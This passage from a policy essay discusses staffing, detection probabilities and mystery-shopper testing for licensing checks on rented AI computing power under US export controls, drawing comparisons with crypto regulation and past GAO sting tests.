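| BIS | 500 to 600 | Export controls on many kinds of goods, with about a dozen officers posted abroad |
| FinCEN | 300 | AML rules for the US financial system; other agencies do most inspections |
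| New York's crypto unit | 60 | About 30 licensed crypto companies |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority | 5,000 | About 40,000 financial firms |

Congress raised the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget for 2026 by about a fifth, to $235 million. The remote access rule will use up some of the increase, because the bureau now has to judge licence applications case by case and watch for countries that tolerate evasion.

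New York has roughly two officials for each crypto company it licenses. At that ratio, BIS would need about 170 people to supervise the 84 rated AI clouds, or nearly a third of its staff in those years. They would need to be able to trace a shell company and to tell from a cluster's records whether it is training a model, and few people can do both. A government could afford to hire them, but it would have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

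An agency of that size could visit every licensed provider regularly. Crypto supervisors have fewer staff per firm, and of the 95 governments that told FATF they license crypto firms, 18 had not reported inspecting any.

### Judging success when one buyer matters

Stopping 95% of criminal transfers would be an excellent result for a bank regulator, but the same rate might not be good enough for compute. If ten banned developers each tried once to rent a large cluster through a front company, and providers caught each with a probability of 95%, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

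A rejected buyer can also try another provider. If a front company applied to all 84 rated clouds, and each had an independent 95% chance of catching it, the company would have a 99% chance of being accepted by at least one. Real checks aren't independent, because a front that fools one provider will probably fool others, and one with an obvious flaw may be caught by all of them. The calculation is still a strong reason to report refused customers, so that the next provider knows about them.

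How much one missed buyer matters depends on the aim. If a government wants to know who the leading developers are, incomplete coverage can work well, since most of them aren't hiding. Export controls can also partly succeed by making computing power slower and more expensive for Chinese companies. But if the aim is to prevent anyone from training a particular dangerous model, one missed buyer could defeat the scheme.

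Officials cannot judge a scheme for licensing and tracing purchases of AI computing power by the number of buyers caught, because a count of zero could mean that the checks deter everyone or that they detect nothing. Illicit crypto transactions are easier to measure because they leave enough traces for rival companies to estimate a yearly total.

Regulators could learn more by posing as customers. In work published in 2014, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails from invented customers to company-formation firms in over 180 countries. Nearly half of the firms that replied didn't ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none. Firms in well-known tax havens complied more often than those in rich countries such as the United States, even though international rules applied to both.

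The GAO used the same approach to test the licensing of radioactive material, where one mistake could be catastrophic. In 2007 its investigators invented a company and, within 28 days, obtained a real licence to buy the material. They altered copies of the licence to remove the quantity limit, and could then have bought enough for a "dirty bomb". In a later test, they succeeded in one of three attempts.

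BIS could similarly ask cloud companies for 2,000 chips on behalf of invented start-ups with hidden Chinese parents. If providers caught all of the first 20 fake requests, officials could be 95% confident only that the miss rate was below about 14%. To conclude with the same confidence that it was below 1%, officials would need providers to catch about 300 in a row. The result would apply only to disguises no better than the ones officials had invented.
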